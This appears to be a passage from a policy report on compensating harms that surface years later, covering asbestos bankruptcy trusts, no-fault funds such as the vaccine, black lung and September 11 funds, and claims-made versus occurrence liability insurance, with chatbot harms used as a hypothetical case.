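By September 2005 the trust had received more than 690,000 claims. The forecasts were much more accurate for cancer than for milder, non-cancer conditions. Cancer claims exceeded the 1993 forecast by 77%, and non-cancer claims exceeded it by 163%. By 2005 cancer claims were 8% below the 2001 forecast, and non-cancer claims were 22% below it.

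Lederer explained that scientists can model cancer cases because they depend on the dose of asbestos. The number of non-cancer claims depends much more on legal rules, publicity and whether lawyers organise mass X-ray screenings. Many of these claimants had scarring or thickening that barely showed on an X-ray and did not affect their health. Alexander Walker, who made the 1983 forecast, had warned that claims could exceed 600,000 if many people with minimal X-ray changes came forward. That is roughly what happened, but his main forecast did not include this possibility.

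Even excellent science would not have produced a good forecast, because the trust also had to predict who would decide to claim. The same problem would arise with any vaguely defined harm that has many mild cases, such as dependence on a chatbot.

In 2002 the trust tightened its criteria and changed its scheduled values. The two judges who supervised it approved the changes in *In re Joint Eastern and Southern Districts Asbestos Litigation* (Weinstein and Lifland, 2002), noting that a growing share of claims came from people without cancer and that the old rules no longer treated everyone fairly. To shield the sickest claimants from most of the cut in the payment rate from 10% to 5%, the trust raised the scheduled value for mesothelioma from $200,000 to $350,000. The payment for mesothelioma therefore fell only from $20,000 to $17,500, while the payment for a typical lung cancer claim with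 underlying asbestos disease fell from $9,000 to $4,750.

Investment returns also helped. The trust received about $2.2 billion in 1988 by Lederer's account, slightly more than Austern's figure. By September 2005 it had paid $3.4 billion and still had about $1.7 billion. Because it got the money early, the trust could pay more than it started with, though still only a small fraction of what victims were owed.

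Manville had a second trust for property damage from asbestos in buildings. By March 1991, it had paid $153.7 million to nearly 25,000 schools and other claimants, according to Education Week (1991). The trust expected to suspend operations after 1993 because it would run out of money. It had no comparable reserve for owners who found or removed asbestos later.

### What trusts have paid and what they pay now

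GAO counted 60 trusts with almost $37 billion in assets in 2011, up from 16 trusts with $4.2 billion in 2000. Between 1988 and 2010, trusts paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion. The true totals were higher because some trusts' accounts were incomplete. The recorded claims averaged about $5,300 each, but many victims claimed from several trusts. Trusts paid between 1.1% and 100% of a claim's assigned value, and RAND's 2010 report put the median at 25%.

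These totals are old, and the trusts are still paying claims. The Manville trust has paid more than $5 billion to over a million claimants, according to *Johns Manville & Asbestos*, a page by Motley Rice, a law firm that helped set up the trust and still advises it. In 2024, 36 years after opening, the trust settled 13,572 claims for a total of about $49.5 million.

Lanier Law Firm's *Johns Manville* lists the trust's current payment percentage as 5.1%, so a mesothelioma claim with the scheduled value of $350,000 pays $17,850 before legal fees. The company left bankruptcy in 1988, and the trust held most of its shares until 2001, when Berkshire Hathaway, its current owner, bought the company. Victims therefore do not share in what the company has earned since, though its annual sales now exceed $8 billion.

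Celotex's rate has both risen and fallen. It rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, according to *Payment Percentage Adjustment* (Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust, 2015). In June 2023, the trustee cut it from 8% to 7% after reviewing forecast claims, assets and expenses (Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust, 2023). The trust's website still listed 7% after its latest news item, in December 2025. The APG Asbestos Trust (2023) raised its percentage in October 2023. A cut is therefore not inevitable, but people still receive less if they claim when the rate is low.

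Britain has smaller trusts from the bankruptcy of the asbestos manufacturer Turner & Newall. In the year to September 2025 they received 526 claims and paid £4.78 million, 9% less than the year before, according to the T&N Asbestos Trustee Company (2026).

### Inconsistent claims and Garlock

A claimant can recover all of their damages from a solvent company but only a fraction from a trust. This gives lawyers a reason to pursue solvent companies first and to play down their clients' contact with bankrupt companies' products. If a jury hears that a worker used five brands of asbestos insulation, it may put less of the blame on a solvent company that made gaskets.

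Garlock, a gasket maker, filed for bankruptcy in 2010 and argued that claimants' lawyers had withheld evidence of their clients' other asbestos exposures. Judge George Hodges allowed it to examine 15 closed cases, and in a 2014 ruling he found that lawyers had withheld such evidence in all 15. In one of them, a former Navy machinist had won a $9 million verdict against Garlock after denying contact with certain insulation, and his lawyers then filed 14 trust claims. Hodges decided that Garlock's past settlements were not a reliable guide to what it owed. He estimated its liability at $125 million, while the claimants' experts had put it at more than $1 billion.

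An earlier Ohio case, *Kananian v. Lorillard Tobacco*, revealed that several trusts had been given contradictory statements about one man's asbestos exposure, according to Shelley, Cohn and Arnold (2008), whose law firm represents insurers.

However, the 15 Garlock cases were not a random sample, so they do not show how common the practice was. The Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that some lawyers had committed fraud, but observed that efforts to blame solvent companies are not necessarily dishonest. After 40 years, it is often unclear which products a worker handled. Claimants' lawyers point out that a trust accepts weaker evidence than a jury would, so a person can honestly meet its criteria without being sure that the bankrupt company's product was to blame. Garlock eventually agreed to put $480 million into a trust, almost four times the judge's estimate.

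GAO interviewed officials from 11 trusts, and none of the trusts that conducted audits reported finding fraud. But the trusts checked whether each claim met their own criteria, which would not normally reveal that the claimant had told a different story to a jury or another trust.

### Secrecy and the deletion of claims data

Solvent companies want access to trust files to look for such contradictions. GAO found that 33 of the 52 sets of trust rules it reviewed protected claimants' confidentiality, often allowing disclosure only with the claimant's permission or under a valid subpoena. Trust officials also worried about the cost of searching files and removing private details. One trust had spent $1 million on lawyers to deal with a demand for every document about every claimant.

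The dispute became more urgent in January 2025, when ten trusts and the company that processes their claims announced that they would generally delete a claimant's data one year after resolving the claim. They said this would protect privacy and reduce the danger from data breaches. Johnson & Johnson, Dow and other frequent defendants sued to stop the deletions. Bloomberg Law's *Asbestos Claims Data Retention Probed by Top Delaware Court* (2026) reported that their lawyer told the Delaware Supreme Court the companies could lose information critical to thousands of cases. Rutz's *Asbestos Trusts Fight Data Preservation Suit In Delaware* (2026) reported the trusts' reply that the companies wanted indefinite control over the private files of more than 1.1 million victims.

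The Court of Chancery let the suit continue in October 2025, relying on a bill of discovery, an old procedure that helps people obtain evidence for a lawsuit. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed this decision in 2026. Justice Traynor wrote that the companies had no present right to the information and had not identified a specific enough future claim (Mealey's, *Delaware High Court Allows Asbestos Trusts To Implement Document Retention Policies*, 2026). In August the court refused to rehear the case (Mealey's, *Delaware Supreme Court Won't Reconsider Asbestos Trust Document Ruling*, 2026), so the trusts may delete their older data.

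Deletion may also hurt future claimants. In 2005 Lederer complained that forecasters lacked a comprehensive database of claims and settlements across many companies, and said such data were critical for improving forecasts of non-cancer claims. Work histories in old files can also help a new claimant show which products a shipyard used. Trusts could address most of the privacy concern by deleting names and medical records but keeping anonymous statistics and lists of workplaces.

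### Costs and the influence of law firms

Trusts are cheaper to run than courts. RAND found that about 95% of trust spending in 2008 went to claimants, up from 71–75% in 2006, when several new trusts were starting up. An earlier RAND estimate for asbestos lawsuits was 69%. All these figures include what claimants then pay their own lawyers, and the trust figures leave out the cost of the bankruptcy, which can last for years. A coalition of asbestos defendants and insurers helped fund the research, but the cost figures favour the trusts.

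A more serious criticism is that too much money goes to people who are not very ill. At ten trusts that published a breakdown for 2007 and 2008, non-cancer claims made up 86% of the claims paid and 37% of the money, though some of these claims were for severe asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that can kill. Many trusts now limit the share of each year's money that can go to milder claims, and some reserve 80% or more for serious ones.

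The same few law firms also represent claimants at many trusts. One firm appeared at 15 of the 26 trusts in RAND's survey, and three others at 11 each. Because a plan needs a 75% vote, a few firms with thousands of clients can block it. *Section 524(g) Without Compromise* (2008), a law review article, argues that this has given the firms a veto in practice, and that courts and companies have deferred to them even when a plan broke bankruptcy law. Experienced firms may get more money for their clients than inexperienced ones would, but their current clients want generous payments now, which leaves less for future claimants.

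The representative of future claimants is supposed to resist this. Changing the payment percentage generally requires the agreement of both the representative and a committee for current claimants. But the representative has no clients who can complain or dismiss them, and the people they represent may not learn of a bad bargain for decades. Manville's future claimants had a representative too, but the trust still paid the first claimants in full, based on a forecast that was far too low.

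### Why class settlements failed future claimants

Companies had also tried to settle future asbestos claims without going bankrupt. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, and a settlement can bind the whole group. In 1993, 20 asbestos companies proposed a settlement that would cover perhaps millions of people who had been exposed but had not yet sued. The lawyers filed the lawsuit and the settlement on the same day. The lawyers representing the exposed people had separately negotiated more than $200 million for clients who already had cases.

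The US Supreme Court rejected the settlement in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) because members of the class differed too much in their exposure, illnesses and legal rights, and because their interests conflicted. Those who were already ill wanted large payments at once, while those who were still healthy needed a fund that would keep up with inflation for decades. The settlement made no allowance for inflation, and nobody had represented the healthy members separately. The Court also doubted that any notice could reach people who did not know they had been exposed, or who felt well and had no reason to read it.

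Two years later, *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* dealt with a settlement that victims could not opt out of. Fibreboard and its insurers offered $1.535 billion and argued that there was no more money, so a court should divide it among all the victims. Insurers would have paid almost all of it, while Fibreboard contributed only $500,000 of its own money and kept a business worth about $235 million. The Supreme Court held that the parties could not create a shortage by agreeing on a figure. It also found that people with present injuries and those with possible future ones needed separate lawyers. Fibreboard eventually entered bankruptcy with its new owner, Owens Corning, and its victims now claim from a trust.

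Section 524(g) deals with some of these objections. It requires a representative for future claimants and a stake in the company for the trust, whereas Fibreboard's owners would have kept nearly everything. It does not solve the problem of notice, because a healthy person is no more likely to read about a bankruptcy than about a class action. The law relies on the representative and the court to protect future claimants who do not know they need protection.

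### Purdue and harms other than asbestos

Section 524(g) applies only to companies that people have sued over asbestos, so it would not help a chatbot company such as Character Technologies, or its future claimants. Courts have sometimes approved similar trusts in cases that did not involve asbestos. A.H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, filed for bankruptcy in 1985, and an appeals court upheld its plan and injunction in 1989 (Widener, *A.H. Robins Company Incorporated*). *Future Claimant Trusts and "Channeling Injunctions" to Resolve Mass Tort Environmental Liability* (Green, Patton and Harron, 2018) describes a trust modeled on section 524(g) for future victims of industrial pollution from a company called Met-Coil.

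Such plans became much harder to arrange in June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* by five votes to four. Purdue made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Its owners, members of the Sackler family, had not filed for bankruptcy but had offered up to $6 billion towards the company's plan in return for protection from opioid lawsuits. The Court held that bankruptcy law does not allow a plan to take away victims' claims against people who have not filed for bankruptcy unless the victims consent. It cited section 524(g) as an exception that Congress had made for asbestos alone.

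A revised Purdue plan, which a bankruptcy judge approved in November 2025, protects the Sacklers only from lawsuits by people who agree to release them. People who do not yet know they have been harmed cannot make that choice. Parent companies or founders who pay into a trust for late harm may therefore still face the lawsuits they paid to end, and will probably offer less. The Supreme Court left open what counts as consent and whether its rule against releases without consent would also apply to a plan that paid every claim in full.

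*Purdue* did not stop bankrupt companies from limiting their own debts, but limiting what they may later owe people who are still healthy remains risky without section 524(g). Young Conaway's *Will Energy Future Have the Energy for Future Claimants?* discusses an energy company's plan that dealt with future asbestos victims without using that section. An appeals court approved the plan, partly because people who missed the deadline for claims could later ask to have their claims restored. That option avoids cutting them off without warning, but it sets aside no money for them.

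### Johnson & Johnson's talc bankruptcies

Johnson & Johnson faced tens of thousands of lawsuits alleging that its talcum powder contained asbestos and caused cancer, which it denies. In 2021 it moved these liabilities into a new company, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. An appeals court dismissed the case in January 2023 because LTL was not in financial distress, since its parent had promised up to about $61.5 billion if needed. A second attempt at bankruptcy failed that July.

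Johnson & Johnson tried again in 2024 through another company, Red River Talc, with an offer worth about $8 billion to $9 billion over 25 years. In March 2025 a Texas judge rejected the plan because the vote on it had serious defects and it would have released parties other than the bankrupt company from claims without proper consent. Johnson & Johnson then returned to fighting the claims in court.

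Under these decisions, courts will dismiss a company's bankruptcy case if it files while it is still rich, which is the best time to collect money for future claimants. By the time the company is in enough financial trouble to use bankruptcy, it may have little left for a trust.

In another talc case, in May 2025, a Texas court considered it necessary to determine whether a supplier's talc contained asbestos in order to decide whether a section 524(g) trust was feasible, according to a summary in ABI's *§ 524(g)*. In the bankruptcy of the talc supplier Imerys, a court required a separate representative for future claimants against the Italian branch. That branch had sold talc around the world, so its victims were a different group from those of the North American companies.

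### Conditions for a workable trust

A trust for harms that appear late needs a substantial part of the company's wealth before other creditors and shareholders take it. It should also keep a claim on later profits for as long as victims may come forward. Manville's trust sold its shares after 13 years, when most of its claims were still to come. Holding them longer would have been risky because the company could have failed. A promise of fixed annual payments from the reorganised company may be better.

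A trust for harms other than asbestos would probably need a new law to bind people who are not yet ill and to protect outsiders who contribute. Without that law, the trust could let future claimants choose between an easy payment and a lawsuit. This would be fairer to them, but contributors would get less certainty for their money.

Future claimants need a representative whom the company did not choose, with money to hire independent forecasters and the power to block an increase in payments. One representative may not be enough if groups of victims have different illnesses or live under different laws. The trust should also start with a low payment percentage and top up earlier payments if its forecasts prove too pessimistic. The Manville forecasts were so poor that starting at 10% would have been more honest than starting at 100%.

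The criteria for payment have to be clear enough for a reviewer to apply without a trial. A diagnosis of mesothelioma and a record of work in a shipyard meet this test fairly well, but "depression after using a chatbot" would qualify many people whom the chatbot had not harmed. The trust should also take over the company's user records on the day it opens, because a claimant 30 years later may have no other proof of having used the product.

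## Compensation funds for defective products and past exposures

A company or a government can also set up a compensation fund without a bankruptcy, and these funds usually pay without proof of fault. Asbestos trusts have to divide what a failed company left behind, whereas a compensation fund may be able to collect more money as claims arrive. This helps with late harm only if the fund still has contributors when the harm appears.

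A fund's designers must decide who pays, what claimants must prove, how to set awards, whether claimants give up the right to sue, and when the fund closes. The table shows these choices for four US funds.

| | General Motors ignition switches | Vaccine injuries | Black lung disease | September 11 illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The carmaker | A levy on each dose | The miner's last employer or, failing that, a levy on coal | Taxpayers |
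| What claimants must prove | The switch probably caused the crash or injury | A listed injury that began within a set time, or causation | Total disability from a lung disease linked to mining | Presence near an attack site and a recognised illness |
| How awards are set | Formula, with no limit on the total | Individual losses, with a cap on pain and suffering | Flat monthly rate plus medical care | Lost earnings plus a capped sum for suffering |
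| Right to sue | Lost on accepting an offer | Lost on accepting an award | No waiver, but workers' compensation law bars most suits against employers | Lost on filing a claim, with a few exceptions |
| Closing date | Six months after opening | None, but each person has three years from the first symptom | None | 2090 |

### General Motors and the six-month window

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position during driving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Some GM engineers had known about the problem for roughly a decade. GM hired Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the first September 11 fund, to decide claims, and agreed to pay whatever he awarded.

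People could apply from 1 August 2014 to 31 January 2015, using police reports, photographs or the car's data recorder to show that the switch had probably caused the crash or injury. Feinberg rejected claims if the airbags had inflated, since that meant the power was on. He ignored carelessness by the driver. For a death, the fund paid $1 million, plus lost earnings and $300,000 for a surviving spouse and for each dependant. Payments for less serious injuries ranged from $20,000 for one night in hospital to $500,000 for more than a month.

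The fund received 4,343 claims and accepted 399 (9%), which cost GM about $595 million. Many applicants sent little or no evidence, so the low acceptance rate does not show how many deserving victims went uncompensated. The accepted claims included 124 deaths. GM had originally linked only 13 to the switch, so inviting claims also revealed how much harm the defect had done.

The fund also paid for crashes before GM's bankruptcy in 2009. The new company had bought the business under a court order meant to free it from such claims. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the order did not protect the new company from ignition-switch claims, because the old company had known or should have known about the defect and had not given the cars' owners proper notice. The hypothetical Character.AI user could cite that ruling against the app's buyer, but she would need evidence of what Character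 Technologies knew.

A six-month window for filing claims can work for car crashes because victims know at once that they are hurt, even if they don't know why. It would exclude nearly everyone with an illness that takes ten years to appear. Even GM's ignition-switch fund didn't cover people who crashed after 2014 in unrepaired cars, so they had to sue.

### Vaccines and the table of presumed injuries

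Congress worried that lawsuits would drive companies out of making vaccines, so in 1986 it created the compensation programme described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). An injured person files a petition against the US health secretary rather than the vaccine's maker, and one of eight special masters, who work much like judges, decides it.

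The programme uses a table that lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must begin. For example, the table includes the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome if it starts between 3 and 42 days after a flu vaccine. A petitioner whose injury matches the table does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, although the government can still try to prove a different cause. Other petitioners must show a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

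Successful petitioners recover medical costs and lost earnings. Awards for pain and suffering and for a death are each limited to $250,000, according to HRSA (2025), the health agency that helps run the programme. Congress set both limits in 1986, and prices have roughly tripled since. A petitioner can accept the award and give up the right to sue the maker, or reject it and go to court.

The three-year deadline is a serious problem for late harm because it runs from the first symptom, even if nobody has recognised it as a vaccine injury. Melissa Cloer, a doctor, had her first symptom of multiple sclerosis in 1997, after a hepatitis B vaccine. She learned of a possible link in 2004 and filed a claim in 2005. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that she was too late and that the law contained no discovery rule.

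However, the law allows changes to the table. When the health secretary adds an injury, people who suffered it up to eight years earlier get two years to file. This would help someone who fell ill promptly but whose doctors discovered the cause only later. Such a person may not qualify for the 25-year deadline under the EU product liability directive.

Because the health secretary controls the table, a new administration can change it. The secretary added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections in 2017. A rule published in January 2021 would have removed them, but the next administration rescinded it. The Congressional Research Service notes speculation in news reports that the current secretary may try to add autism, although courts could review such a change.

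### Black lung and the levy on coal

Black lung is an incurable disease caused by years of breathing coal dust. Under the federal programme, the miner's last employer normally pays the benefits. The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays if no employer is liable or if the liable employer fails to pay. The fund gets most of its income from a levy on coal. In fiscal 2025 it was paying 8,939 beneficiaries, while mine operators were paying 6,767, according to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

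Congress wanted the coal industry to bear the cost of black lung benefits, so in 1978 it began taxing coal at 50 cents per ton from underground mines and 25 cents from surface mines. Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo (2023) recount in *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* that the tax soon proved too low. Congress doubled it from 1982 and raised it by 10% in 1986, to $1.10 and 55 cents, with a ceiling of 4.4% of the sale price. Those rates still apply, but inflation has eroded them for 40 years, while benefits rise with federal pay.

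The fund borrowed from the Treasury to cover the gap and owed interest on the loans. In 2008 Congress wrote off $6.4 billion of debt, refinanced another $6.5 billion and extended the higher levy. Officials then expected the fund to be free of debt by 2040. But power companies were switching away from coal, and US production roughly halved over the next 15 years. Congress also let the levy fall back to its 1978 rates for all of 2019 and nine months of 2022. Exported coal is exempt from the levy because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

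The most severe form of the disease has returned in central Appalachia at rates last seen in the early 1970s. The Department of Labor projects that in fiscal 2027 the levy will cover the fund's administrative costs and only 44% of its benefits. The fund will pay an expected $115 million in benefits and $291 million in interest that year, and it will have to borrow about $4.2 billion, mainly to repay the previous year's short-term loans.

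### How a levy runs short

The coal fund's trouble could affect any product that people stop buying before its harms appear. Suppose each unit sold leads to an average of $1 in compensation claims two decades later. Planners expect sales of 100 million units per decade. Over 50 years, they would collect the levy on 500 million units but pay only $300 million in claims, all from the first three decades of sales, so they set the levy at 60 cents per unit.

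In fact, sales fall to 60 million units in the second decade and 20 million in the third, and then stop. Ignoring interest and inflation, the fund's accounts look like this:

| Decade | Units sold | Levy received | Claims paid | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | $60 million | $0 | $60 million |
| 2 | 60 million | $36 million | $0 | $96 million |
| 3 | 20 million | $12 million | $100 million | $8 million |
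| 4 | 0 | $0 | $60 million | −$52 million |
| 5 | 0 | $0 | $20 million | −$72 million |

The fund looks solvent for 20 years. If the planners notice the problem at the start of the third decade, they have $96 million to meet $180 million of claims. Raising the other $84 million from the last 20 million units would require a levy of $4.20 per unit, seven times the original rate. That would probably reduce sales further, and the last customers would be paying for harm to people who bought the product decades earlier.

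A levy of $1 from the beginning would have raised exactly $180 million. Falling sales would not have mattered, because the levy on each unit would have covered the harm from that unit. The 60-cent levy depended on later customers to pay for harm from earlier sales. But somebody has to estimate the $1 levy before any claims arrive, and in this example none arrive for 20 years.

The vaccine levy has avoided this problem and built up a surplus of several billion dollars. Demand for vaccines is steady because new children are born every year, and most injuries on the Vaccine Injury Table appear within days or weeks, so the levy can follow claims fairly closely. Chatbot subscriptions could decline as coal did, and much faster. Character.AI went from launch to bankruptcy in about four years.

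### September 11 and the closing date that moved

Congress created the first September 11th Victim Compensation Fund within two weeks of the attacks. The fund paid about $7 billion, mostly to the families of people who died that day, and stopped taking claims in December 2003. But many rescue workers and residents who had breathed toxic dust developed cancers and lung diseases after it closed.

Congress reopened the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund in 2011 with a fixed budget and had to add money in 2015. In February 2019, the fund was running short again, and the official in charge announced cuts of 50% to awards for people already waiting and 70% for anyone who applied later. Congress removed the fixed budget that July, and the fund repaid people the amount it had cut from their awards. Taxpayers will now cover eligible claims until 2090.

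Claims to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund peaked at about 12,000 in 2019, 18 years after the attacks. The fund still received nearly 900 claims a month in 2025, and about 780 a month in the first seven months of 2026. By the end of July, it had received 111,443 claims since reopening and awarded $18.4 billion, according to its *VCF Program Statistics* (2026). Many more claims may follow, because over 400,000 people may have been exposed in New York alone.

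People who are still healthy can register with the fund, which preserves their right to claim if they fall ill. Nearly 200,000 people have registered. The fund also lets people amend a claim, for instance when they develop another illness, and has decided more than 22,000 amended claims. So a person with asthma can claim now and still seek compensation if they later develop cancer.

Proving exposure gets harder every year. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* says claimants struggle to find documents or remember details that would show they were at the sites. The fund's staff have responded by asking employers, unions and charities for lists of people who were there. A software company could supply much better lists, but only if it had kept its account records.

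### Speed, rejection rates and overheads

The four funds differ greatly in how quickly they decide claims and how many they accept.

| Fund | Time to a decision | Claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | About a year for the whole scheme | 9% |
| Vaccine injuries | 2 to 3 years on average | 50% since 1988, about 85% recently |
| Black lung | 0.7 years (median), but 3 to 7 years after an appeal | 11% |
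| September 11 | About 16 months for complete claims | About 81% found eligible |

Congress intended special masters to decide vaccine injury petitions within 240 days. Petitions now take two to three years, and more than 3,400 were waiting in September 2025. The number filed each year has risen by 62% in a decade, but the law still allows only eight special masters. After 240 days without a decision, petitioners may withdraw and sue the vaccine's maker. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes one lawyer who filed and then withdrew about 320 cases so that his clients could sue, many of them over the Gardasil vaccine.

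The 50% acceptance rate for vaccine petitions reflects 13,310 compensated petitions and 13,360 dismissals, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). Almost a third of the dismissals came in fiscal 2011 and 2012, when the special masters were clearing thousands of petitions that blamed vaccines for autism. According to Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025), 85% of petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025 ended in payment. About 60% of the programme's awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The programme has therefore probably paid some people whom vaccines did not harm, but litigating every case fully would also cost money.

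A separate US fund, which covers treatments used in health emergencies, including Covid-19 vaccines, has been much harsher. People have only one year from treatment to apply, the fund does not pay their lawyers, and they cannot appeal to a court. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 2026 the fund had rejected 7,855 of the 8,004 claims it had decided, or 98%, and paid 90 people. Some of the difference must come from the claims themselves, since many lacked medical records. Still, two federal funds for vaccine injuries have produced almost opposite results, so the label "no-fault" is a poor guide to a claimant's chances.

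Employers can slow a fund down by appealing approved claims, as has happened with black lung benefits. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026) examined almost 53,000 miners' claims and found that 40% of initial approvals led to an appeal, typically by the mine operator, compared with 6% of denials. Appeals reversed only about 2% of all initial decisions, yet 2,620 miners with approved claims died before their cases closed. The fund pays benefits during an operator's appeal, but some miners are afraid to spend the money because they may have to repay it if they lose. The repayment is typically more than $35,000 for a miner with one dependant.

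The 11% approval rate is partly due to the requirement that miners be totally disabled. Miners often apply too early and succeed years later, once the disease has progressed. A fund for late harm that counts each person's repeat applications as separate claims will look stricter than it is, though applicants still receive no payments from it while they wait.

About 16% of the September 11 fund's eligibility decisions were denials for procedural reasons, such as missing documents, and only 3% were on the merits. Administrative costs are under 3% of the fund's spending, excluding the fees of claimants' own lawyers, which the law generally limits to 10% of an award.

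The vaccine programme pays petitioners' lawyers itself, sometimes even when the petition fails. These fees rose from 7% of its payments in fiscal 2011 to 31% in fiscal 2025. One reason is that the average award fell from about $860,000 to $138,000 as the programme took on many more adults with flu vaccine claims, and a small claim can take nearly as much legal work as a large one. Even so, 69% of the money went to petitioners after legal fees. RAND's older estimate for asbestos lawsuits is that claimants received the same share but had to pay their lawyers out of it.

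The black lung program has the highest overheads. Its 2025 budget set aside $94 million for administration and $132 million for the fund's benefits, or 71 cents per dollar of benefits. The same staff also handle rejected claims and those that mine operators pay, so this ratio overstates the administrative cost of a successful claim. Still, funds can be expensive to run, especially if companies can contest each award.

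### The effect on careless companies

Critics argue that a fund lets companies treat injuries as a predictable expense. The vaccine levy does little to reward safety, because a maker that reduced its injury rate would still pay the same levy. The levy is 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so it is $2.25 for the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and 75 cents for a flu vaccine. Yet among petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, the programme compensated about 3.1 people per million flu doses and 1.2 per million doses of the combined vaccine. These rates do not measure total harm, because awards differ in size.

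The coal levy has a similar weakness, because a mine with excellent dust control pays as much per ton as a dusty one. In 1977 Congress considered higher rates for types of coal thought more likely to cause disease, but some worried that this would be hard to administer. Making the last employer pay first gives mines a stronger reason to protect their workers. This incentive weakens when a miner has worked for several companies, since the last one may pay for dust he breathed elsewhere, and it disappears if the employer goes bankrupt.

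The return of severe black lung does not prove that the fund made mine operators careless. Miners now cut through more rock to reach thinner seams, which produces more dangerous dust, and nobody can observe how the same operators would have behaved without the fund.

GM's fund paid out about 0.4% of the company's 2014 revenue, but in 2015 GM also agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case over the switch. The criminal case could punish GM for concealing the defect, while the fund paid victims without making them prove the concealment. Since a regulator can still fine or prosecute a company that pays into a fund, the objection is strongest against a fund that also shields companies from those penalties.

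### People left out and taxpayers left paying

A clear list of eligible injuries makes decisions faster, but it excludes people near the boundary. Railway workers and people living near mines cannot claim black lung benefits, even if they breathed coal dust. Relatives who fell ill from washing a miner's dusty clothes cannot claim them either. Letting people prove their cases individually, as the vaccine program does for injuries not listed in its table, reduces this unfairness but requires more lawyers and makes cases longer.

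Governments often end up paying when a compensation fund runs short. This happened with the coal fund against Congress's wishes, whereas the September 11 fund relied on taxpayers from the start. Spending public money is easier to defend after a terrorist attack than after a company has profited from a harmful product.

The cost to taxpayers can also be very hard to predict. Another federal programme covers people who became ill after working on nuclear weapons, with exposures going back to the 1930s. Its estimated future cost rose from $84.3 billion to $107.3 billion in one year, according to the Department of Labor's *Energy Employees Occupational Illness and Compensation Act (EEOICPA) Liability Estimate* (2025). The largest reason was a higher forecast of long-term medical inflation, which added $15.4 billion. An outside actuary considered anything from $80.5 billion to $119.2 billion reasonable.

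That programme has more than 20 years of claims data, but the number of people it covers is still unknown. Medical care accounts for 92% of the estimate. A fund that promised fixed lump sums would be much easier to budget for, but people who needed decades of care would bear the risk that their care cost more than expected.

### What a fund for late harm would need

The levy on each unit should cover the harm that unit is likely to cause, and collection should begin with the first sale. The fund must save this money rather than spend it on other people's claims. The first estimate of the harm will probably be wrong, so independent actuaries should review it every year, and a regulator should be able to change the rate without a new law. Companies should pay more if they or their products have worse records, although new products will have no record.

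A levy cannot raise more money once sales have stopped. Legislators should therefore specify in advance who will cover a shortage, such as the surviving companies in the industry or an insurer. Otherwise, either the fund will have to cut awards, as the September 11 fund did in 2019, or taxpayers will have to cover the rest.

The list of injuries should come from scientists whom neither the industry nor the current government can easily replace. The list needs time limits that fit each disease, and the fund should reopen old cases when an injury is newly recognised. Harms with many other causes, such as depression after chatbot use, would probably need individual review or smaller payments instead.

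Exposed people should be able to register while they are healthy. Like a trust, the fund would need the company's user records. A claimant who accepts money for one illness should keep the right to claim for a different one later. The fund should stay open for at least as long as the harm can take to appear. If nobody knows how long that is, reviewing the closing date every few years is safer than fixing it at the start.

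## Liability insurance for claims that arrive late

A liability insurer collects premiums while a company is still selling its product and promises to pay certain claims against the company. Unlike a levy, a policy the company has already paid for does not depend on later sales. Standard liability policies also still bind the insurer if the company goes bankrupt, so a victim may be able to collect from the insurer when the company has nothing left. Whether a victim can collect for a late harm depends mainly on the type of policy.

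### One harm under two types of policy

Suppose a man uses a new companion chatbot from 2026 to 2028, falls ill in 2031 and sues the developer in 2036.

Occurrence policies cover harm that happens while they are in force, so the developer would look for the ones it held between 2026 and 2031. Those policies would still apply if the developer had closed in 2033, or if its insurer had stopped covering chatbots by then.

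A claims-made policy covers claims made while it is in force, so the developer would need one in force in 2036. That policy's retroactive date, the earliest date of an event it covers, must also be no later than the event behind the claim. If the developer's last policy has ended, it needs an extended reporting period, often called tail cover, which gives it extra time to report claims over earlier events. A new insurer may instead agree to cover earlier events, an arrangement known as nose cover.

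| The developer's insurance | Does it cover the 2036 claim? |
|---|---|
| Occurrence policies from 2026 to 2031, then nothing | Yes |
| Claims-made policies every year to 2036, with a 2026 retroactive date | Yes |
| The same, but a new insurer moves the retroactive date to 2033 | No |
| Claims-made policies to the end of 2032, then 60 days to report | No |
| Claims-made policies to the end of 2032, then seven years to report | Yes |

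Automatic reporting periods are short. PropertyCasualty360's *claims made vs occurrence coverages* (2023) gives 60 days as an example, and *Claims-Made vs. Occurrence Policy*, a guide by the large US insurer The Hartford, gives 30 to 60 days as the usual range. That is enough time to forward a lawyer's letter to the insurer, but it doesn't cover a claim from a user who falls ill years later. A company can usually buy a longer period, but only around the time the policy ends, when it may be running out of money.

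Coverage also depends on how a policy defines a claim. Some policies let the policyholder report a possible claim and then cover the lawsuit whenever it comes, while others require a demand for money. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Types of Medical Malpractice Insurance Policies* (2008) gives the example of a medical accident in 2002 that a doctor reported in 2004 and that led to a lawsuit in 2008. The 2004 policy would cover the lawsuit under the first definition, and the 2008 policy would cover it under the second. If the doctor had moved from an insurer that required a demand for money to one that accepted only new reports, the doctor might have no coverage under either policy.

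Claims-made cover is cheap at first because few people claim in the year of the event. The price then rises each year and approaches that of an occurrence policy after about five to eight years, according to the American Academy of Actuaries. A company that closed after four years would never pay the full price, and its cover would end before most late claims arrived.

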